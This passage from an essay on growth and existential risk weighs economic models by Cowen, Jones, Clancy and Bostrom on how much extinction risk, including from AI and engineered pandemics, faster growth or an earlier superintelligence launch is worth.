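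The safest rate can also change as technology advances. If the next stretch brought inventions four times as dangerous and the standing hazard stayed at 0.1%, cumulative risk over that stretch would be 0.25 at 2% growth and 0.20 at 1%. The society would do best to grow at 2% now and slow down when it reached that stretch.

### Why nobody can say what the rate is

Someone who knew that today's total hazard was 0.2% a year, half of it from invention, would still not know the safest growth rate. It also depends on how sharply the danger from invention rises with speed. Keep growth at 2% and today's hazard the same, but replace the square in the example with other powers:

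| Power of g | Safest growth rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% |
| 1.1 | 16% |
| 1 or less | No upper limit |

The safest rate could easily be high, for example if running experiments together is only slightly more dangerous than running them in sequence. A society would then have to grow far faster than any country does now before further growth made it less safe. But there is no record of existential catastrophes from which to estimate the power, and smaller accidents may not be a good guide to it.

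The split between danger from existing technology and danger from invention matters just as much. In the quadratic example with a 0.2% hazard, the safest growth rate would be 6% if nine-tenths of the hazard came from existing technology, and about 0.7% if nine-tenths came from invention.

The forum reader riceissa divides Ord's 19% estimate so that existing dangers account for between 0.3% and 4%, which points towards the low end. If all the rest came from the act of invention and rose with the square of the growth rate, the safest rate would be between 0.2% and 1%, compared with growth of 2% today. That probably overstates the case for slowing down, because much of the danger Ord expects from future inventions might last long after their introduction, which would give a society reason to move past them quickly.

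The example also leaves out two indirect benefits of growth that Trammell and Aschenbrenner include: earlier protective inventions and an earlier willingness to pay for safety. Both would tend to raise the safest growth rate. Much of that increase would disappear if governments failed to use the new wealth and tools for protection.

2PM takes the paper to mean that slower progress is safer only in extremely narrow circumstances. But the passage it reproduces shows only that the safest growth rate is above zero. That rate could be 0.2% or 10%, and if it is below the world economy's present growth rate, slower growth would be safer.

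## Over what time horizon does maximising growth make sense?

Suppose a society could grow somewhat faster by accepting a slightly higher chance of destroying itself. Whether this is a good trade-off depends partly on how much time civilisation has left. Faster growth now could improve a large share of all future life if civilisation has a few centuries left, but would mostly affect the early part of its future if it has a million years.

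The economist Tyler Cowen argued for putting growth first in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He gives people in the distant future as much weight as people alive today, a view that usually leads longtermists to put safety first. He reaches a different conclusion largely because he expects civilisation to end within a thousand years.

### Cowen's rule

In his own summary of the book for the online magazine Cato Unbound (2019), Cowen argues that a society should maximise sustainable economic growth without violating absolute human rights. He says little about these rights, which serve mainly to rule out atrocities. His definition of growth covers GDP as well as leisure, the state of the environment and other goods that official figures omit.

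Cowen starts from an old problem in economics. Almost every policy helps some people and harms others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen thinks this problem mostly disappears when the difference in wealth between the possible outcomes is large enough. For nearly everyone, Denmark today is a much better place to live than Denmark in 1930. Policies that lead to a much richer society are therefore good, even if some people lose by them at first.

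Small differences in growth eventually add up to differences of this size. If the United States had grown by one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, Cowen writes, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. After 55.5 years, two extra percentage points of growth a year make income three times what it would otherwise have been. Cowen compares a well-run economy to the economist Frank Knight's Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that keeps growing for ever. Economies can keep growing in a similar way because people rarely lose good ideas and can build new ones on them.

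These later gains count for little if one discounts them. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 39 billion lives in 500 years. Cowen accepts discounting for money but not for well-being. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return in the distant future, only a little older. He says it would be absurd to care less about their lives because their ship was faster.

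Equal concern for every generation does not necessarily favour growth. Cowen (2007) cites the economist Robert Solow's requirement that consumption per head be equal over time, which would give nobody a reason to make the future richer than the present. Cowen's rule also assumes that benefits add up, so that a gain lasting for centuries can outweigh a loss lasting for a decade.

The rule's practical requirements are less clear. In his review *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with Cowen's main claims but complains that Cowen recommends little beyond more investment and more growth. Hanson asks whether readers would accept stronger measures, such as abolishing inheritance taxes, giving members of Congress 20-year terms, or letting investment funds reinvest their returns for centuries until they own most of the world's assets. Cowen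 replied that he had already endorsed much of the list, though not Hanson's suggestion of presidents for life.

### Seven more centuries

Maximising growth makes sense only if civilisation lasts long enough for growth to compound. In the 2018 interview, Cowen accepted that if civilised society may end quite soon, it is the wrong guide, and people have to fall back on simple moral duties. He thought humanity was extremely unlikely to disappear within a century. In his essay for Cato Unbound, he wrote that the book's weakest point was the related worry that progress tends to reverse itself, which would keep the benefits of growth from lasting.

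The argument also weakens if civilisation lasts too long. In a talk at Stanford, Cowen guessed that advanced civilisation would continue for another 600 or 700 years. He argued that higher growth over that period would be much better for the world, but that the future would not be so valuable that people should always choose safety over growth.

In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen about the talk. Cowen had largely forgotten it, but he remembered a half-joking estimate of 700 or 800 years. He explained that people who assume a very long horizon become completely averse to risk and care only about safety. At a seminar of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, he likewise said that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods. He said his argument works best for people who share his more modest timescale.

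He expects war to end civilisation. A major war is unlikely in any one year but likely over enough years, and he worries about what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He thinks a false warning of attack or an unstable leader is more likely to cause such a war than a totalitarian enemy with better bombs.

His estimates are not very consistent. At a constant hazard of 0.14% a year, civilisation would last 700 years on average. But in 2018 he put the chance of a collapse into a violent and much poorer world within 1,000 years at 10% or more. A chance of exactly 10% would imply a hazard of about 0.01% a year and an average survival time of about 9,500 years.

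### What faster growth is worth over 700 years

To see what Cowen's horizon implies, suppose a typical person's annual welfare is 4 today and rises by about 0.01 each time consumption rises by 1%. This is the case where gamma is 1, so welfare depends on the logarithm of consumption. A starting value of 4 means that a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Suppose also that population stays constant and nobody discounts the future.

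If consumption grows at a rate g for T years, total welfare is

4T + gT²/2

Over 700 years, 2% growth gives a total of 2,800 + 4,900 = 7,700, while 2.5% growth gives 2,800 + 6,125 = 8,925, about 16% more. Someone maximising the expected total would therefore accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 1 − 7,700/8,925, or about 14%, for the faster growth. If 700 years is the average survival time under a constant hazard instead of a fixed end date, this maximum risk rises to about 16%.

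No real policy could guarantee an extra half a percentage point of growth every year for the next 700 years. A reform that raised growth by that much for ten years would leave people about 5% richer from then on. This would add about 0.45% to total welfare and justify a risk of about the same size.

The answer also depends heavily on gamma. When gamma is 1.5, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, people today already enjoy two-thirds of all the welfare that consumption could ever give them. Growing at 2.5% instead of 2% for 700 years adds only about 1% to total welfare over that period.

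Cowen might accept this, because he is not a utilitarian. He says a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. He also values creativity, discovery and beauty for their own sake, and thinks richer societies have more of them. His case for growth over several centuries therefore depends on these goods continuing to increase with wealth after extra comfort has stopped making people much happier.

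### Why growth cannot compound for ever

If gamma were 1 and consumption could compound without limit, a longer future would strengthen the case for risking extinction for faster growth. Over a million years, an extra half percentage point of annual growth would justify a 20% risk of extinction. But even at 2% growth, consumption would end up about 10^8,686 times as high as it is today.

The Milky Way contains roughly 10^70 atoms. An economy growing by 2% a year would reach 10^70 times its present size in about 8,100 years, and each atom would then have to support as much economic activity as the whole world does now. Energy would become a constraint sooner. If energy use grew tenfold every century, or about 2.3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy in about 2,450 years.

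People can get more value from the same energy and materials, so output could keep growing for a while after energy use levelled off. They could also spread through space, but nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. An economy that grew in proportion to this volume would grow by 0.3% a year after 1,000 years of expansion and by 0.0003% a year after a million.

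When gamma is above 1, welfare levels off even if consumption never does.

The table shows the largest immediate extinction risk worth accepting to grow at 2.5% a year instead of 2%. In the cases where growth reaches a limit, consumption stops rising at about 485 million times its present level, which takes 1,000 years to reach at 2% growth and 800 years at 2.5%.

| Years civilisation has left | Gamma 1, growth without limit | Gamma 1, growth reaches a limit | Gamma 1.5, growth without limit |
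|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 700 | 14% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.008% | 0.0007% |

Once welfare levels off, each further century increases the loss from extinction but barely increases the benefit of having grown faster. If growth has a limit and a million years lie ahead, the ten-year reform would justify an extinction risk of only about one in 480,000. More generally, reaching the plateau 100 years sooner gives people at most 100 extra years at that level, which is 0.01% of a million years.

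These calculations assume that civilisation can survive on the plateau for a very long time. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, civilisation would last only 1,000 years on average, not much longer than Cowen expects.

### A small chance of a very long future

Cowen could accept all this and reply that a million-year future is unlikely. The blog Applied Divinity Studies (2021) argued in a review of his book that this reply would not be enough. Cowen called the review excellent and published an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress*.

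Applied Divinity Studies imagines three equally likely futures, in which humanity dies out within 100 years, within 1,000 years, or after a million years or more. If every year is equally valuable, the longest future contains about 99.9% of the expected value. Even with a 99% chance of 1,000 years and a 1% chance of a million, the longer future contains 91%. Growth would still bring humanity to its highest level of welfare sooner, but the loss from arriving late is tiny compared with the loss from extinction.

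The same reasoning lowers the risk worth accepting for half a point of growth. Suppose someone is 99% sure that civilisation has 700 years left, but sees a 1% chance that it has a million years with a limit to growth. With gamma at 1, the acceptable risk falls from 14% to about 0.5%. It is 3.7% if the chance of a million years is 0.1%, and 11% if that chance is 0.01%. Cowen would have to be more than 99.9% sure of his horizon before he could safely ignore the longer one.

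He resists this kind of argument. He told Patel that it resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else, and that people need a rule that works for humans on Earth. But in the 2018 interview he answered pessimists with an expected-value argument, saying that progress would still dominate the calculation even if it had only a 63% chance and decline had 37%. He can consistently accept this argument and reject the first, because 63% isn't a small chance. He would still need to say how small a chance has to be before people may ignore it. A threshold of 1% seems too high, since people insure their houses against less likely disasters.

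Hanson makes the opposite criticism of Cowen. He notes that Cowen claims only some chance that growth will continue for ever, and argues that basing all policy on such an unlikely future will almost certainly look like a huge mistake later. The same objection could be made to giving up growth for the sake of an unlikely million-year future.

The case for maximising growth also depends on what ends after 700 years. Cowen told Patel that civilisation as we know it may not persist, but some humans might survive. Suppose civilisation collapses every 700 years for a million years, and each time recovers to today's level and grows again. Extra growth now would improve only the first of about 1,400 cycles and add about 0.01% to total welfare, whereas extinction would prevent all the later ones. A short horizon therefore supports Cowen's rule only if little of value follows the collapse.

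According to Applied Divinity Studies, Cowen acknowledged that the far future matters in expected value calculations. He thought this was still a reason to do the practical work of improving institutions, which he also considers the best way to help future generations under his own rule.

### Delay against risk

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, compared the loss from delay in settling space with the loss from extinction, 15 years before Cowen's book appeared. With very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happy lives in the part of the universe that humans can reach, so each year of delay means that an enormous number of those lives are never lived. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space, rather than the speed of progress.

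Suppose a settled universe would produce welfare V each year for T years. A one-year delay loses V, while an extra probability p of extinction loses p × V × T in expectation. The two losses are equal when p is 1/T, however large V is. If T is a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a delay of ten million years.

Cowen told Patel that people who expect humans to colonise galaxies can believe in a very long future without becoming obsessed with safety, because the gains from expansion are so large. Cowen himself thinks the speed of light and the difficulty of travel will keep people on Earth. But larger gains make extinction proportionally worse. The prospect of settling space is a reason to grow faster only if settlement makes humanity safer, for example because no single war could reach every colony.

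A long horizon doesn't necessarily favour slower growth either. Patel asked whether stagnation might be riskier, because a civilisation may need growth to solve the problems it is bound to face, and Cowen agreed. The ten-year leap in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, whereas the benefit of just reaching a better life ten years sooner is at most 0.001% in a million-year future. Over that horizon, growth matters almost entirely through its effect on safety, whether good or bad.

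Bostrom addresses his conclusion mainly to utilitarians who count the welfare of everyone who might ever live. He thinks those who count only people who will exist whatever we choose should accept a modified version of it. They have more reason to hurry, since the people they count may not live to see a benefit that comes late.

### If progress also brings the end closer

Ord pointed out in an essay for Forethought that advancing all progress by a year can do more harm than good if the end of civilisation also comes a year sooner. In the 700-year example, with 2% growth and gamma at 1, welfare rises from 4 to 18. If civilisation skips a year ahead and still ends on the same date, it loses a year at 4 and gains one at 18, for a net gain of 14. If the end also comes a year earlier, it loses 4. Skipping ahead is worthwhile if there is more than a 22% chance that the end date is fixed.

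With gamma at 1.5, the chance has to be above two-thirds. Welfare is already at two-thirds of its maximum, so a year at the end is worth only 1.5 times as much as a year now. Ord's objection is therefore strongest against people who think today's rich societies already have most of what wealth can provide.

Ord argues in the Forethought essay that we know too little about how progress and extinction are connected to be confident that advancing progress is good. He recommends either learning more about this or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change where humanity is going and not just how soon it gets there.

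He also thinks it would be very hard for a small group to advance all of science, politics and morality by a year, and much more plausible that it could reduce existential risk by 0.0001%. In a million-year future, the two achievements would be worth about the same, even if faster progress did not bring humanity's end forward.

People who discount the future can answer Ord, because the year civilisation loses is far away. In the example with gamma at 1, skipping ahead makes each of the remaining 699 years better by 0.02, or about 14 in total, but removes a final year worth 18. At a discount rate of 2%, the gains are worth about 1 today and the lost year about 0.00002.

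In a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, an online discussion, Ord describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Cowen cannot give this answer because he refuses to discount well-being. He has to rely on his claim that growth and stability usually go together, so that faster growth would not bring the end closer.

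## How much danger is faster growth worth?

Cowen expects growth and stability to go together. If they don't, a society that wants to grow faster than the safest rate has to accept a higher chance of catastrophe, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Below that rate there is no conflict, since faster growth makes people both richer and safer. To compare lives with living standards, economists express the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption.

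Jones (2023) applies this method to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. At that ratio, a permanent 1% rise in consumption justifies a one-time risk of death of at most about one in 600.

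### Forty years or none

In Jones's first model, using AI raises the growth rate, g, to 10% a year but carries a constant hazard, δ, of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years, T, to use it. For simplicity, all the growth and danger happen at once. Consumption rises from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Survivors then consume at the new level for ever and face no further danger.

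One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of danger, and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops when it reaches g/δ. If δ is 1% a year, that is 10. The question is then how much richer people have to become before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

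How much consumption must grow to raise v from 6 to 10 depends on gamma. When gamma is 1 (log utility), v rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so it takes four such steps, or a 55-fold increase. When gamma is 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so a 57% increase is enough.

| Gamma | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
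|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones's paper does not include the row for 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, but it follows from his formula.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never uses the AI, whether gamma is 1, 2 or 3. With log utility, raising the hazard by one percentage point therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Jones says he made up both hazards, and that the range of reasonable uncertainty surely includes both.

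Even with log utility and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the case for using AI for the full 40 years is weak. If welfare is 6 today, expected welfare is 6.55 after 20 years of AI and 6.70 after 40. The second 20 years add only about a fifth of the total gain but raise the chance of extinction from 18% to 33%. A planner with any doubt about log utility would have good reason to stop sooner.

The discount rate makes no difference in this model, because the higher consumption from AI and the loss from extinction are both permanent. A society that turns down AI stays at today's consumption for ever. If faster growth only brought people to a plateau sooner, a million-year horizon would make them far more cautious.

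The risk people would accept also depends on how much they consume. With gamma at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years' consumption to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would want to use the AI even at a hazard of 2% a year, while the richer one would refuse it at 1%. A calculation based on average consumption doesn't show this disagreement, even though a catastrophe would kill both people.

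### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Adopting AI brings a one-time, immediate risk that everyone dies. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept in return for different benefits.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
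|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when gamma is 2. On Jones's figures, Americans today have six-sevenths of the maximum welfare that consumption could provide. After the planner discounts the future, ordinary growth would supply half of the missing seventh, so AI adds only a fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1%. When gamma is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain death for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a gamma above 1.

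Longer lives have a much larger effect because their value doesn't shrink as people get richer. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. It also lowers the planner's effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

Caring more about the future can make the planner either more cautious or less. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, with gamma at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

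The 91% figure assumes a fixed birth rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. Both figures assume that without AI, nobody would ever find a way to lengthen lives. If slower medical research would eventually have done so, AI only brings the benefit forward, which justifies a smaller risk.

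Jones gives two other reasons for caution. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse. He also notes that it may be best to wait until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) examines when a pause would be worthwhile. An error in its original code meant that it missed the best policy in some cases. In the corrected results, pausing is best for some parameter values where the original results did not favour it.

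### Paying to reduce the risk

If AI is coming anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Jones does not claim this was the right amount. But American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

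In Jones's baseline case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Counting only the welfare of people alive today, he concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

To allow for uncertainty, he also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

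These figures look too high by Jones's own reasoning. He estimates that removing the avoidable half of the risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that half. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones appears to compare a decade of spending with a value of life measured in single years. With both in the same units, the benefit is a tenth as large, and the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero.

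With that correction, 15.8% is the right answer for an extinction risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Heavy spending could therefore still be justified, but not for a 1% risk unless safety were cheaper than he assumes.

Reducing the risk may well be cheaper than in Jones's baseline, where a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would cost roughly $9 trillion, or about a third of a year's American GDP. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a cut of that size would cost $400 billion, less than a twentieth as much. At that price, it would be well worth paying to reduce a 1% risk.

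### Science that also brings pandemics

Jones assumes a hazard and works out what to do about it, while Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tries to base the hazard on forecasts. He focuses on biology, where better science may let more people engineer deadly viruses. Clancy told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he began the work believing, as economists who study innovation generally do, that faster science was obviously good.

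One way to weigh growth against danger is to imagine pausing science for a year. Discoveries would then arrive a year late, so people would be slightly poorer and less healthy in every later year than without the pause. The ability to engineer new viruses would also arrive a year late, so people living through the pause would gain a year without that danger. Clancy asks how deadly the new viruses would have to be for the delay to be worthwhile.

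Leaving aside the end of civilisation, Clancy estimates that the harm from science would outweigh its benefits only if the dangers it creates killed more than about 0.15% of the world's population every year, on average. That is about 12 million people a year at today's population, well above the roughly 7 million deaths recorded in the whole Covid-19 pandemic. He also estimates that an average dollar of science spending does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

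He uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to judge how likely such deaths are. About half of its 170 participants were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who had good records of predicting short-term events. They debated the questions in groups, saw other groups' arguments and could revise their forecasts. The table shows their final median forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

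| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The experts' forecasts imply an annual chance of about 0.36% of such a pandemic between 2030 and 2050. Even at that rate, the average one would have to kill about 42% of humanity to reach Clancy's break-even point. He finds both groups expect far fewer deaths than that, so ordinary pandemics, even terrible ones, do not make faster science harmful.

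The possibility that a virus could end civilisation changes the result. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of death from the new dangers about 20 times as high as the superforecasters' do, and an annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, faster science is harmful if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of society's present welfare. If the extinction risk were 140 times lower and nothing else changed, that threshold would be 14,000 years.

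Most views about the future fall between these two thresholds or above both. If the future lasted 1,000 years at today's welfare and population, faster science would be harmful on the experts' forecasts but beneficial on the superforecasters'. With a secure million-year future, it would be harmful on both, as long as faster science raises the chance of extinction and does nothing to reduce it later.

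Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He considers the tournament's forecasts the best available, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. The tournament gave prizes for accuracy on outcomes in 2024 and 2030, which are weak evidence about 2100. The two groups also still disagreed after long discussion.

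The experts' forecasts also imply that the annual chance of a major engineered pandemic falls from about 0.36% before 2050 to about 0.05% afterwards, though the decline is only suggestive because these are medians of separate answers. If science eventually provides the defence, faster science could shorten the dangerous period. Clancy also considers the possibility that advanced AI provides the defence without much help from academic science. In that case, speeding up biology would make the weapons available before the defence was ready.

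### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want somebody to launch an AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old for ever. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the alternative is never to launch, an immediate launch raises life expectancy as long as

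(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that the AI kills everyone. This is true for any p below about 97%.

The cut-off depends heavily on how much longer people would live and how much they care about distant years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the cut-off would be 33%. If people discounted future years by 3%, a life of 1,400 years would be worth less than twice as much as a life of 40 years, and the cut-off would be 44%.

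Launching later may be better than launching now or never. Suppose safety work lowers p by a fixed percentage each year, while about 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. It pays to wait as long as the risk is falling fast enough to make up for those deaths. In Bostrom's model without discounting, the best time to launch is when p falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces p. The table combines this formula with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

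| Yearly cut in the AI risk | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is fast, and often pointless if it is very slow. Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best policy from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be much better than life today, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch.

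Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system. In one scenario, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. If the system existed today and its initial risk was 20% or 50%, the best pause before launching it would be about 1.3 years. If the system were still five years away, building it sooner and then pausing would be better.

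Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on an early burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, and on developers being willing to stop when they have a finished system and competitors are close behind. He accepts that any one company's lead is now only a few months, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

The best launch time for a person also depends on their age and health. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with five years left to live would do best if the launch came when the risk had fallen to about 65%, while someone with 60 years left would do best to wait until it had fallen to about 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

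Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does describe conditions in which people should wait for years. But his method counts the death of everyone as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and gives no weight to the people who would then never be born.

### Present people or all future people

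In 2003, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. He does not withdraw that conclusion in his 2026 paper, where he considers what follows if only present people count and leaves the case where future people count too for later work.

Someone who cares only about humanity's permanent survival should wait much longer to launch a superintelligence than someone who counts only present people. Suppose safety work cuts the AI risk from a launch by 10% a year, society otherwise faces an existential hazard of 0.1% a year, and a successful launch removes that hazard for good. The person who cares only about permanent survival should wait until the AI risk falls to h/(h + r), where h is the existential hazard and r is the rate at which the AI risk falls. That threshold is about 0.9%, compared with 19% for the person who counts only present people. If the AI risk starts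 at 50%, the waits are about 38 years and nine years. Both people think a superintelligence should eventually be launched, but after 38 years most adults alive today could be dead or very old.

The papers therefore answer different questions:

| Work | Whose welfare counts | What happens without the risky step |
|---|---|---|
| Jones on the AI dilemma | Present and future people, with later years discounted | People die at the ordinary rate, but humanity is safe |
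| Jones on safety spending | People alive now, with one future generation added in a variant | AI arrives anyway |
| Clancy | Present and future people, with a separate value for the long-run future | The biological danger arrives later |
| Bostrom | People alive now | People die of age and disease, and other catastrophes remain possible |

Counting only present people does not always favour speed. Jones's spending paper counts only them and still finds that large risks justify large sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should base their policy on this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They say a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument as a guide because it would require people to reduce existential risk even when that meant extreme sacrifices for them.

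### If standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that much of the economic literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. The objection applies most clearly to Jones's AI dilemma, in which humanity faces no existential risk if it leaves the AI switched off.

Adding even a small lasting hazard changes his results. With gamma at 2 and growth of 10%, the planner accepts a one-time risk of up to 4.9%. If society without AI faced an existential hazard of 0.1% a year and a successful AI removed it, the planner would accept up to 9.6%. If a successful AI instead created a lasting hazard of 0.1% a year in an otherwise safe world, the acceptable one-time risk would fall almost to zero. The objection supports faster growth only if the new technology makes the world safer after its introduction.

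A milder form of the objection applies to Clancy's model. The biological danger arrives eventually even if science slows, but in the basic model, faster science only brings the danger forward and never ends it. Clancy considers separately whether science could shorten the dangerous period. The objection doesn't apply to Jones's spending paper, which assumes that AI will arrive and covers only how much to spend on making it safer.

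Bostrom stresses that the status quo is unsafe, but in his calculations the main danger is death from ordinary causes. With safety progress of 10% a year, adding an existential hazard of 0.1% a year to a death rate of 2.5% only raises the risk at which present people should want a launch from 18.6% to 19.2%.

For someone who counts all future people, the standing hazard is nearly the whole reason to launch. If that hazard were zero and safety work kept reducing the AI risk, that person should keep waiting almost indefinitely, because the only downside would be a delay that is tiny compared with a million-year future.

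## What long-run dangers does slow growth bring?

The models that favour faster growth mostly count the extra time a slower society spends exposed to existing dangers. Slow growth might also create new dangers, by turning people against each other or by leaving careful countries vulnerable to reckless ones. Even a small increase in the hazard rate, from 0.1% to 0.12% a year for 50 years, would add 0.01 to cumulative risk, as much as a ten-year pause at the present hazard rate.

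### Stagnation and intolerance

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues that people who are getting richer tend to become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy, and that stagnation tends to reverse this. He explains that people compare their living standards with their own past or their parents', and also with those of the people around them. Only the first comparison can favour everyone at once.

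Friedman says there is ample evidence that people compare their incomes both with their own past incomes and with other people's. He calls it "simply an assumption" that doing well on one comparison makes the other feel less urgent. If it does, people whose incomes are rising will mind less when immigrants or minorities also get ahead. When incomes stagnate, people can feel successful only by doing better than their neighbours.

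The evidence in Friedman (2007), *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, is mostly historical. He follows American attitudes to immigrants through 150 years of good and bad economic times. Anti-immigrant violence broke out in the 1850s and largely disappeared during the industrial expansion after the Civil War. Hostility returned during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s and faded when growth resumed after 1900. Congress passed the restrictive quota laws of 1921 and 1924 after two downturns that followed the First World War, and reformed them in 1965, during what was then the longest expansion in American history.

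American incomes stagnated for two decades starting in the mid-1970s, and Friedman (2005), in *The Moral Case for Growth*, links this to renewed hostility to immigrants, a retreat from affirmative action and the spread of private militias. In Germany, the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had hit the country harder than any other in Europe.

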